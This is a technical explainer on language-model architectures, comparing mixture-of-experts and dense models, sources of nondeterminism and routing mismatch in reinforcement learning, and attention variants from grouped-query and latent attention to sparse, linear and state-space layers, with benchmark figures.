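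The most obvious reason to choose a dense model is memory, because an MoE model must keep all its experts in memory even though each token uses only a few. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the engineer Luv Verma compared the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, with the dense Qwen3-4B. Each ran on one H100 GPU. The MoE model's process used about 70 GB of memory and the dense model's about 17 GB. The MoE model also generated text at roughly a third of the speed, 4,618 tokens per second against 12,767.

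The lower speed is surprising for a model with fewer active parameters. Batching is a likely cause. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token. If a server handles 64 tokens at once and the router spreads them evenly and independently, those tokens together use about 98% of the experts in each layer, so the GPU has to read nearly all the weights.

The MoE model, which needs the extra memory, scored 93.75% on 256 grade-school math problems, compared with 92.58% for the dense model, a difference of three questions. The test was too easy for both models to show much about how useful the extra parameters are, and they might help more with obscure facts. Still, someone who wants to run a model on a phone or a single graphics card has good reason to prefer the dense design.

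### The same prompt, different outputs

In 2023, users noticed that GPT-4 could give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the sampler always picks the most probable token. One popular explanation was that expert routing caused the variation. This assumed that GPT-4 was an MoE model, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

Some MoE software limits how many tokens each expert can process in a batch. Suppose a batch has 256 tokens and each goes to 8 of 256 experts. The average expert then receives eight tokens, and the software might reserve ten slots per expert to allow for some unevenness. If 13 tokens are routed to the same expert, the layer skips that expert's contribution for three of them. Since a server combines requests from many users in one batch, whether a token gets a slot depends on other users' requests. Dense models have no such limit, so by this argument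 their outputs should not vary.

In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a more general explanation of why the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel, and many kernels split up their sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

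Thinking Machines found this problem in normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, all of which dense models use. It also rejected another common explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. The server's computation gives exactly the same result when the batch is exactly the same.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

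The model in that test was Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model, so the 80 texts don't show that dense models vary too. The test does count against the capacity explanation, at least for this software, because the variation disappeared completely when Thinking Machines changed only the arithmetic. If tokens had been losing their slots to other requests, fixing the order of addition would not have eliminated the variation.

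In one test of both dense and MoE models, Verma ran a single prompt in five different batch contexts and counted the distinct completions, then repeated the whole test five times. The dense Qwen3-8B always produced one completion, but the dense Qwen3-14B produced two, as many as the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Another MoE model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, averaged 3.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found that accuracy at temperature zero varied with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones reduced the variation considerably.

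Dense models also produce batch-dependent output. Verma's first run suggested a clear contrast between dense and MoE models, with two texts for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but repeating the test gave different counts. The models also differ in size and family, and Verma did not record which experts were used. Routing may plausibly make output less stable, but these counts support that only weakly.

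A model's answer often stays the same when its text changes. Another of Verma's experiments tested prefix caching, which reuses stored results when prompts begin with the same text. Switching it on changed the output of Qwen3-8B, a dense model, on 47% of math problems, but only 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right.

If Qwen3-8B is right about 90% of the time, as in Verma's other runs on the same test, those changes imply an error consistency of about 0.84 between the model and itself. Serving conditions alone can therefore lower the score somewhat below 1. Researchers who test two models on different servers could mistake some of this variation for a difference between the models.

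### Routing mismatches in reinforcement learning

Rounding differences can cause bigger problems during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more probable. Labs usually use one program to generate the answers quickly and another to recalculate each token's probability and update the weights. Both use the same weights, so the probabilities should match.

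Ma and colleagues checked how closely a model's expert selections match when it runs in two different programs. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 math problems in SGLang, then ran the roughly 20 million resulting tokens through the model in Megatron. About 10% of the routers selected different experts in the two programs. The selections differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six layers for the average token.

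In the worked example above, the eighth expert scored 1.0 and the ninth 0.999, so a small rounding difference can swap them. One swap usually does little harm, because the expert at the cutoff has the smallest weight of the eight. That weight is at most one-eighth of the total, and in the example it is 4%. Many swaps in one token's path do more harm, because each one changes the input to all the later routers.

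Ma and colleagues compared the resulting probabilities using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the programs were about ten times as frequent in the MoE model as in the dense one.

Rollout routing replay reduces the mismatch between the generating and training programs by recording which experts the generating program selected and making the training program use the same ones. The training program still calculates the weights gᵢ from its own scores, so the router can continue to learn. With replay, the KL divergence fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, which is good evidence that routing caused most of the extra mismatch.

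The effect on training was large. The table shows results for a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with one weight update per batch of answers. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. TIS is an earlier correction that reweights each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a cap. Each score is an average over four sets of math problems at the best point of the run.

| Method | Best average score | Training collapsed at step |
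|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | 105 |
| GRPO with routing replay | 71.8 | No collapse in 180 steps |
| GRPO with both | 70.1 | No collapse in 180 steps |

By the time the plain GRPO run collapsed, more than 10% of tokens had probabilities that differed by over a factor of two. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. Replay also prevented a collapse when Ma and colleagues trained the model on software engineering tasks and when they trained a different model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It slowed training by about 3%.

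Methods other than replay also work. When training started from the base model instead of the fine-tuned one, TIS alone prevented a collapse, and replay scored only 1.5 points higher. Training with GSPO, an algorithm that reweights whole answers instead of single tokens, also remained stable without replay when there were several updates per batch. Ma and colleagues report one run per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

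A second source of routing mismatch arises when a lab makes several weight updates from one batch of answers. The router changes during these updates, so later updates may use different experts from earlier ones. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) therefore distinguishes two forms of replay. One reuses the expert selections that the training program made before the updates began, which addresses only the changes in the router. The other, which Ma and colleagues use, takes the selections from the generating program and addresses both sources of mismatch. Both forms are meant to let developers train an MoE model as if it were dense.

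Dense models also have this problem. Thinking Machines trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model without correcting for the mismatch, and its reward collapsed partway through. When the two programs gave exactly the same probabilities, training went smoothly. Routing thus makes an existing problem worse. This affects a finished model's behavior indirectly. A lab that hasn't solved the problem may have to stop reinforcement learning early, and its model will then reason less well. The model would make more errors, but there is no particular reason to think it would make them on different questions.

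### How far experts specialize

Routing could affect errors more directly if experts specialized by subject, as their name suggests. If one group of experts handled law and another chemistry, poor training of one group could leave the model with a gap that a dense model wouldn't have.

Evidence from pruning suggests that the division of experts by subject is only partial. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) builds a smaller dense model from the eight most important experts in each layer. The choice of experts depends on the text used to judge importance, so the study repeated the selection with text from several domains. On average, 4.33 of the eight experts in a layer were the same for every domain, while 2.83 experts per layer were selected for only one domain.

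Changing about a quarter of the selected experts shifted final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Training after the pruning may have made up for some of the knowledge lost with the removed experts, so experts in an intact model could matter more than this small difference suggests.

Verma's work on quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, supports the same conclusion. After quantization, Qwen3-30B-A3B chose a different top expert 31% of the time, and at least one of its selected experts changed 87% of the time. The routers' own weights had not changed, but the rest of the model had become slightly less precise, which altered the vectors the routers received. Yet scores on tests of knowledge, math and programming fell by only 1.8 to 2.6 points. If each expert held knowledge that no other expert had, this much rerouting should have lowered scores more.

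A dense model from the same family, Qwen3-14B, lost 3.0 points in programming after quantization but was roughly unchanged on the other two tests. The MoE model's broader decline might be an effect of routing. It might also be noise, since a quantized Mistral model scored slightly higher on all three tests, which is hard to explain otherwise.

Some models, such as DeepSeek V4, use hash-based routing, in which a fixed formula assigns each token to experts according to the token's identity. In layers that work this way, the selection doesn't depend on scores, so rounding cannot change it. The experts are designed to specialize in particular tokens, a much finer division than subjects such as law or chemistry. A single legal question contains hundreds of tokens and would therefore use many of these experts.

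All of this makes it doubtful that the experts are separate specialists. An MoE model probably has some experts whose failure would hurt performance on one subject more than on others, but a typical answer takes thousands of expert selections, and many of the experts involved can partly substitute for one another.

### Dense and MoE models compared directly

It is hard to compare a dense model and an MoE model trained on the same data because the two cannot match in both total parameters and computation per token. With the same total number of parameters, the MoE model does less computation per token, so it needs more parameters to match the dense model's computation.

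*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares MoE and dense models with the same total parameters and training computation. At 2 and 3 billion parameters, the MoE models did best when about 20% of their parameters were active for each token. Large released models use a much smaller share, presumably because their developers care more about computation than memory.

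Comparing models at equal computation also makes differences in their errors harder to explain. A sparser model uses less computation per token, so it can train on more text with the same total computation. In one set of MoE models with 6.5 billion parameters, the version with 9% of its parameters active trained on 605 billion tokens and the version with 13% active trained on 443 billion. If those two models missed different questions, the extra text might be the reason. The study also included models trained on a fixed set of text several times, which performed only slightly worse. Training models this way would suit a comparison of errors better, though the study compares how well the models predict text.

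*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) keeps the data the same and varies the routing layout. It measures prediction error as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Two quite different layouts, trained on web text with three seeds each, had average perplexities of 34.25 and 34.22, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. The models were tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that developers have considerable freedom in router design. Models with nearly equal average perplexities could still make different errors.

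One result suggests that sparsity changes a model's balance of abilities. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning scores across a range of MoE models rose to a point and then fell. The pattern was the same at every sampling temperature, so randomness in the output did not cause it. If scores on factual questions keep rising where reasoning scores fall, a very sparse model will make relatively more reasoning errors than a less sparse one with the same average score. The experiments on looping suggested that looped layers may have the opposite effect.

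*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that leaving most experts inactive filters out noise, which would make MoE models less sensitive to small disturbances than dense ones. The reinforcement learning results instead suggest that routers amplify small disturbances. Both could be true, since noise that would only have affected inactive experts does no harm, but noise can still change which expert the router picks when two are nearly tied. The paper's language experiments used small classifiers attached to a frozen model's internal activations, so they don't settle which effect is stronger in a complete MoE model.

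Direct comparisons of MoE and dense models' behavior have mostly used models that also differ in other ways. Kabir Grover's *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) tested two MoE models and a dense one on 240 arithmetic problems at temperatures from zero to one. Of the two models trained to follow instructions, the MoE model Mixtral-8x7B scored about 30% at every temperature, and the dense Qwen2.5-3B stayed near 12%. OLMoE-7B, an MoE model without instruction training, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover concludes that instruction training, not sparsity, determines how stable a model is.

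The experiment doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion, because the only model without instruction training was also the least accurate, and the experiment included no dense model without instruction training for comparison. But Mixtral's steady scores show that an MoE model need not become unreliable as the temperature rises.

Grover also sorted the mistakes by type. All of Qwen's failures were wrong numbers in the right format, compared with about 57% of Mixtral's, and around 22% of Mixtral's involved invented steps. This contrast may reflect how the two companies trained their models to follow instructions, rather than a difference between dense and MoE models. The prompt asked for the final number only, and Mixtral followed that instruction just 59% of the time, while Qwen always did. Grover's scoring program also took the first whole number in each reply as the answer,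 so a reply that restated the problem before solving it could count as wrong.

Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data, which include a coefficient for MoE designs, have the same difficulty. Google's Gemma 4 family is closer to a matched pair than most releases. It has a dense model with 30.7 billion parameters and an MoE model with 25.2 billion, and both mix sliding-window and full attention in the same five-to-one ratio. Comparing their wrong answers question by question would be easy, but the dense model has 60 layers and the MoE model has 30, so a difference in errors could come from depth instead of routing.

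## Attention that stores or reads less

Attention determines which earlier text a token can draw on, so changing it could cause errors more directly than changing an MoE router, which selects the weights that process the token. A model can't use a fact that none of its layers read. GQA and MLA reduce what a layer stores in the KV cache, while sliding windows and sparse attention mainly reduce what it reads.

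### Grouped-query attention

Under GQA, the size of the cache depends on how many sets of keys and values the query heads share. If a layer has H such sets, called key-value heads, with d numbers each, it stores this many numbers per token:

2 × H × d

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model with 64 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so 16 query heads share each key-value head. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and a token takes up 2 × 4 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per layer, where the 2 counts keys and values. In ordinary attention, where query heads don't share, it would take up 16,384.

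Heads in the same group compare their queries with the same key for each earlier token, but they can still weight those tokens differently because their queries differ. In multi-query attention, the extreme case, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. The smallest Gemma 4 model works this way.

Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) note in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that both variants perform somewhat worse than ordinary attention. Plain GQA is still common, though. For example, IBM's Granite 4.1, a dense 30-billion-parameter model from April 2026, uses GQA in all 64 of its attention layers.

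### Multi-head latent attention

MLA, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its V2 model, can reconstruct keys and values from the compressed vector that it stores for each token. If h is the token's vector as it enters the layer, the steps are:

compression: c = W₁h

reconstruction: k = W₂c and v = W₃c

position key: p = RoPE(W₄h)

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the vector h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512. The reconstructed keys and values have 16,384 numbers each, 128 for each of 128 heads. The cache holds only c and the position key p, which has 64 numbers.

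The software can avoid reconstructing every earlier key at every step, which would take a lot of computation. For one head with query q, the score q·(W₂c) equals (W₂ᵀq)·c, so the software transforms the query once and compares the result directly with each stored c. For the values, the layer can similarly average the compressed vectors first and then expand the result.

The usual way of marking position breaks this shortcut. Most models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's place in the text. In the dot product, only the difference between the two angles matters, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. If MLA rotated its reconstructed keys, the score would become q·(RW₂c), where the rotation R is different for every distance. No single transformed query would then work for all the earlier tokens. As Wang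 and Kantarcioglu explain, the software would have to reconstruct the keys.

DeepSeek's solution was to leave the reconstructed keys unrotated and put position in the small separate key p, which all 128 heads share. Each head also gets a small rotated query r, and its score has a part for content and a part for position:

score = (q·k + r·p) / √(128 + 64)

Together, the two parts take up 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes each, that is 1,152 bytes per layer, or 68.6 KiB across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers. The table compares this with what the same 61 layers would store under ordinary attention and under GQA.

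| Attention type | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 128 heads of 128 | 32,768 | 3,904 KiB | 372 GiB |
| GQA, 8 key-value heads of 128 | 2,048 | 244 KiB | 23 GiB |
| MLA | 576 | 68.6 KiB | 6.5 GiB |

MLA saves memory at the cost of some computation. During generation, each head computes dot products over 576 numbers, compared with 128 for GQA.

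Developers have reached different conclusions about how multi-head latent attention (MLA) affects quality. Wang and Kantarcioglu were surprised that MLA beat ordinary attention in DeepSeek's ablations, because its compressed matrices can hold less information than the full ones. They suspect that the separate position key explains the gain, but DeepSeek did not test that key on its own.

Z.ai at first found the opposite. Its technical report *GLM-5* (2026) compares MLA with a version of GQA that has eight key-value heads. GQA scored 53.3 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while MLA scored 48.9. On HumanEval, a programming test, GQA scored 38.5 and MLA scored 33.5. Z.ai was training with Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. When Z.ai changed Muon to treat each head's part of the matrix separately, MLA's scores rose to 51.8 on BBH and 36.7 on HumanEval.

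Z.ai describes the adjusted MLA as matching GQA, but those scores fall slightly short of that. A change to the optimizer still recovered about two-thirds of the loss on both tests, so most of the apparent effect of the architecture came from how Z.ai trained it.

### Sliding windows mixed with global layers

A sliding-window layer in Arcee's Trinity Large reads only the most recent 4,096 tokens, which is about 4% of the text at the end of a 100,000-token document. Developers normally put three to six such layers between full-attention layers, called global layers.

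The window limits how much a layer stores as well as how much it reads. MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has nine global layers and 39 layers with a 128-token window. Raschka's gallery lists its cache as 217.5 KiB per token, but 195 KiB of that belongs to the window layers, which can discard anything older than 128 tokens. Their part of the cache stops growing at about 24 MiB, after which each new token adds only 22.5 KiB.

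A distant fact can still reach the current token if a global layer reads it directly or if the window layers relay it, since a token 100 positions back may already contain information from 100 positions before that. Relaying is less reliable because the tokens in between have to carry the fact before anything in the text indicates that it will matter.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined what happens in Gemma 4 when text falls outside the window. Each prompt contained text, then an image, then a question. At the standard setting, the image took up about 1,080 tokens, so the question could not attend to the opening text in the window layers. The image received 51 to 60% of the question's attention in those layers. With the image cut to 261 tokens, the question could attend to the text again, and the text received 37 to 49% of its attention and the image 14 to 19%.

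The smaller number of image tokens may explain some of that drop. But the window clearly affected what the model read, shifting attention from the text to the image. That shift does not necessarily mean the answers changed.

Z.ai measured the effect on answers in an older model with 9 billion parameters and 40 layers of full attention. It limited half the layers to a 4,096-token window and, at first, did no further training. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts and tracking variables, the altered model scored 94.87 on texts of 4,000 tokens, compared with 95.19 for the original. It scored 54.02 compared with 93.67 at 8,000 tokens, and 6.51 compared with 75.28 at 128,000 tokens.

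Z.ai then trained the altered models on another 190 billion tokens. In one version, window and global layers alternated. In the other, a search determined which layers kept full attention. The table gives the scores at 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Alternating windows | Windows placed by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 75.28 | 44.93 | 69.59 |
| MRCR (finding an earlier passage in a long conversation) | 35.39 | 28.83 | 33.58 |
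| HELMET-ICL (learning a task from many examples) | 77.36 | 63.52 | 74.60 |
| RepoQA (finding a function in a body of code) | 65.83 | 39.33 | 51.17 |

Both altered versions have 20 global layers, so the difference between them comes from where those layers are. Some layers of the original model apparently did most of the long-distance retrieval, and limiting one of them to a window did far more damage than limiting its neighbor. Even the better version lost almost 15 points on RepoQA.

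Windows probably do less harm in released models than these results suggest. Z.ai added windows to a finished model, whereas a model trained with windows from the start can learn to use its global layers for distant retrieval. MiMo-V2.5 has a far smaller window and a smaller share of global layers, yet Xiaomi offers it for texts of up to a million tokens. Xiaomi would be unlikely to do so if the model failed as badly as the alternating version did.

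### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

A window keeps recent tokens whether or not they matter. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) instead learns which tokens to read. DeepSeek added it to an MLA model in September 2025, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ·kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. The queries qⱼ and the weights wⱼ come from the current token, while kₛ is one short key for the earlier token. Suppose two heads have weights of 1 and 0.5. An earlier token with dot products of 2 and −3 scores 2, because the negative product counts as zero. Another token with products of 0.5 and 4 scores 2.5 and ranks higher. The main attention then reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one in 64 in a text of 131,072 tokens.

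The indexer can't learn from next-token prediction in the usual way, because a token it leaves out doesn't affect the output and so produces no gradient. DeepSeek instead trains it to imitate full attention. For the first 2.1 billion tokens of training, the main attention still reads everything, and only the indexer's parameters change as it learns to match the main attention's weights. DeepSeek then turns on the selection and trains the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens.

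In this second stage, training compares the indexer with the main attention only on the tokens the indexer has selected. The indexer gets no direct signal about relevant tokens it skipped, so it could keep missing the kinds of tokens it missed after the first stage.

DSA reads less of the cache but stores slightly more. The cache must keep every token, since any might be selected later, and must also hold the indexer's keys. When Moonshot converted the 24 MLA layers of Kimi K3 to DSA for K3.1 Pro, the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The extra 6 KiB matches the size of one 128-number indexer key in each of those layers.

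The indexer also has to score every earlier token, even though the main attention reads only a few. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that each layer repeats this work, and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that on long texts the indexer takes most of the time needed to generate a token. Neighboring layers tend to select many of the same tokens, so one layer can often use another's selection. GLM-5.2 runs the indexer in one layer and reuses the result in the next three.

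Other methods search for the top tokens without scoring all of them. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures such methods by recall, the share of the true top tokens that they find. At 95% recall, a method would miss about 100 of the 2,048.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, moved from plain GQA to its own sparse attention method in June 2026. MiniMax M3 uses it in 57 of 60 layers, and the successor released in October uses it in all 60.

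MiniMax Sparse Attention selects blocks of 128 neighboring tokens, which a GPU can read faster than scattered single ones. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it. Each GQA group selects its own 16 blocks, always including the current one, and so reads up to 2,048 tokens. DSA instead makes one selection for all heads. Lai and colleagues calculate that MiniMax's method needs 28.4 times less attention computation per token than full attention for a million-token text. The measured speedup in generation was 7.6-fold.

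They also ran an unusually large comparison, training three versions of a 109-billion-parameter MoE model on the same 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention after a short warm-up, and one used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Sparse after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
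| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER at 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| EgoSchema (video questions) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |

On the last four tests, the two sparse models differ more from each other than either does from the full-attention model, although they share the same architecture. When MiniMax introduced sparse attention seems to have mattered as much as whether it did. Chance may also explain some of the differences.

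Smaller experiments showed that training the indexer badly can harm the rest of the model. At first, the training signal that made the indexer imitate the main attention could also change the main attention, and scores on short general tests gradually fell. Lai and colleagues think the main attention was becoming simpler so that the indexer could match it more easily. The decline disappeared when they confined the signal to the indexer.

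Another experiment compared the sparse model with one that read only the first block and a sliding window, with both models reading the same total number of tokens. The windowed model was worse at predicting text from agent tasks throughout training. However, its design was more restrictive than those in released models because it apparently had no global layers to make up for the windows.

### From selection to compression

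In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 went further by merging groups of neighboring tokens into single cache entries. Some of its layers use compressed sparse attention, which applies a DSA-style indexer to the merged entries. Others compress the text more heavily, presumably until it is short enough to read in full. The smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers of the first kind, 20 of the second, and two that use only a sliding window.

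V4-Pro has 61 layers, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, but its long-range cache grows by 9.6 KiB per token, about a seventh of V3's 68.6 KiB. V4.1-Flash, the causal encoder-decoder from September, reduces this growth further by sharing entries and selections between layers. Compression introduces a new risk, because merging tokens may lose an exact detail, such as one digit of an account number, even if the indexer finds the right group.

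Other developers have mostly copied the middle stage of this path, which combines MLA and DSA. Tencent switched abruptly, since its April preview model still had 80 layers of plain GQA. One model built on MiMo-V2.5 uses DSA in its nine global layers and keeps windowed attention in the other 39, so no layer has full attention. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash is one of the few non-DeepSeek models to use DeepSeek's heavy compression, which it has in 37 of its 43 layers.

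Most of the developers that chose not to use these methods are outside China. Meta, Google, Arcee and Thinking Machines Lab all use GQA with a mix of windowed and global layers. It is hard to say whether they tested DSA and found it worse or just preferred a simpler design.

### Which errors could follow

GQA and MLA shouldn't make a layer particularly likely to miss distant text, because every token still attends to all the earlier ones. There is also direct evidence that MLA mostly changes how keys and values are stored. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) converts models trained with ordinary attention to MLA by splitting their existing key and value matrices into smaller factors. The conversion is approximate, but the old weights would probably not be of much use if MLA required a very different way of processing text.

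Windowed and sparse attention can leave a fact out completely, whereas full attention gives every earlier token some weight. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that in sparse attention, a token outside the selected set contributes nothing to the layer's output. If a layer selects 2,048 tokens, the token ranked 2,049th is left out, though another layer may still select it. When several layers share one selection, as in GLM-5.2, a missed token has fewer chances to be selected by another layer.

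Selecting tokens loses information, although *GLM-5* calls DSA "lossless by construction" because the indexer can reach any token. When Z.ai added an indexer to a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and left the model's other weights fixed, the RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.21 to 71.35. Training the whole model on 150 billion more tokens brought the score back to within 0.35 points of the original, so the rest of the model can learn to work with less information.

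After that kind of training, models miss little in long-context tests. DeepSeek found no substantial decline after adding DSA to V3.1. In an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the experimental version of V3.2 scored four points higher than its predecessor. But it had trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which may have hidden a small loss from DSA.

The more detailed results suggest that any loss might be in combining facts from different passages. Z.ai compared GLM-5's base model before and after adding DSA, using 128,000 tokens of text. The version with DSA was at least as good at finding planted facts. Its score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD, where a single passage contains the answer, but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from different passages.

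MiniMax's results at the same length are similar. Its sparse model gained 2.2 points on planted facts but lost about one point each on variable tracking, question answering and counting frequent words. It also lost 2.1 points on a group of tasks that involve ranking and using retrieved documents. Its overall RULER score was nearly the same as with full attention (72.12 compared with 72.00). Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in long-context retrieval remains.

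A plausible explanation is that an indexer does well when the question resembles the fact needed to answer it. If a question asks where the director of a film was born, the passage about the film is easy to find. The passage about the birthplace may never mention the film, so its relevance becomes clear only once the model knows the director's name. Counting words across a whole document is hard because the evidence is spread over more tokens than the indexer can select. The losses are only a few points and seem to come from single training runs, so this pattern could be a coincidence.

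If the pattern is real, a model with full attention would be a useful reviewer for a sparse model's work on long documents but would add little on short questions. When a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, DSA selects all of them and gives the same result as full attention with the same weights. Most exam questions are shorter than that, although a long chain of reasoning can take the total past the limit. Leaderboards of short multiple-choice questions therefore can't show much about whether sparse attention makes models err differently.

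## Linear attention, state-space layers and hybrid models

Every attention method covered so far stores something for each earlier token or small group of tokens. A fixed-memory layer instead summarizes all the earlier text in a state that stays the same size as the text grows. Once the state loses a detail, that layer no longer has it, whereas a sparse-attention layer that skips a token can still select it at the next step because the token remains in the cache. Fixed-memory layers therefore have a clearer way of causing distinctive errors. Almost all large models that use them are hybrids, which also keep some attention layers.

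### Replacing the cache with a running matrix

Linear attention drops the softmax from ordinary attention and uses the raw dot products of queries and keys as weights. The output for token t is then

oₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ, where i runs over all tokens up to t

The blog codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, shows why this removes the need for a cache. Each term is a number times a vector, and regrouping it puts the query outside the sum:

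oₜᵀ = qₜᵀ (Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ) = qₜᵀSₜ

Here kᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix that contains every product of a number in the key with a number in the value. It doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can add it to a running total S as soon as token i arrives and then discard the key and value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Softmax rules out this regrouping because it exponentiates each dot product and divides by the total, which ties every weight to the current query.

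If each key and value has 128 numbers, S has 16,384 numbers per head. An ordinary KV cache for one head reaches that size after 64 tokens and keeps growing. Some versions of linear attention also transform the queries and keys and divide by the total weight. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is equivalent to a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a state forward.

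Updating the state one token at a time would leave most of a GPU's capacity unused, so the software for Kimi K3 processes 16 tokens together and updates the state once per group. According to Codepointer, this gives the same result as the token-by-token calculation.

### Decay and the delta rule

A running total never removes anything. Suppose a text says that a shop has one red bicycle and two green ones, and later that it has four red ones. Let the key for red be (0.6, 0.8) and the key for green (0.8, −0.6), and let each value be a single number. After the first two facts, the state is

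1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.2, −0.4)

Reading it with the red key gives 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 1, which is correct. The third fact adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8), so reading with the red key now gives 5, the sum of the old and new counts.

The delta rule fixes this by first reading what the state returns for the key, then writing only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

In the example, the state returns 1 for red and the new value is 4, so the layer adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the state. The new state, (4.0, 2.0), returns 4 for red and still returns 2 for green. The model computes βₜ from the current token. The example uses a βₜ of 1, which replaces the old value completely, while a βₜ of 0.5 would make the red key return 2.5, halfway between the old and new values.

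A layer can also forget by decay, multiplying the old state by a factor αₜ between zero and one before it writes. Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the delta rule, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each row of the state its own decay factor. The table shows what each rule would do with the third fact.

| Rule | New state | Red (correct: 4) | Green (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (4.6, 2.8) | 5 | 2 |
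| Decay only, α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3.0) | 4.5 | 1 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (4.0, 2.0) | 4 | 2 |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 0.5, β = 1 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 | 1 |
| KDA, α = (1, 0.5), β = 1 | (3.90, 2.07) | 4 | 1.88 |

The delta rule alone does best here only because the two keys are at right angles. If the model looks up blue bicycles with the key (1, 0), the state (4.0, 2.0) returns 4, although the text never mentioned blue bicycles. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a program for running models, calls this crosstalk. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can all be at right angles to one another, so a long text will produce overlapping keys. Decay reduces the interference by clearing out old material, but it may also clear out something the model still needs.

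KDA makes forgetting more selective, but a single β still controls the whole rewrite (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives erasing and writing separate sets of gates. In a test of 1.3-billion-parameter models with no attention layers, forcing the two sets to be equal made every reported score worse, though each version was trained only once.

### Mamba's state-space layer

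Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, reaches a similar recurrence from another direction. State-space models come from control engineering, where they describe a system by a state that sums up its past. For one number x in each token's vector, the layer computes

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜ·hₜ

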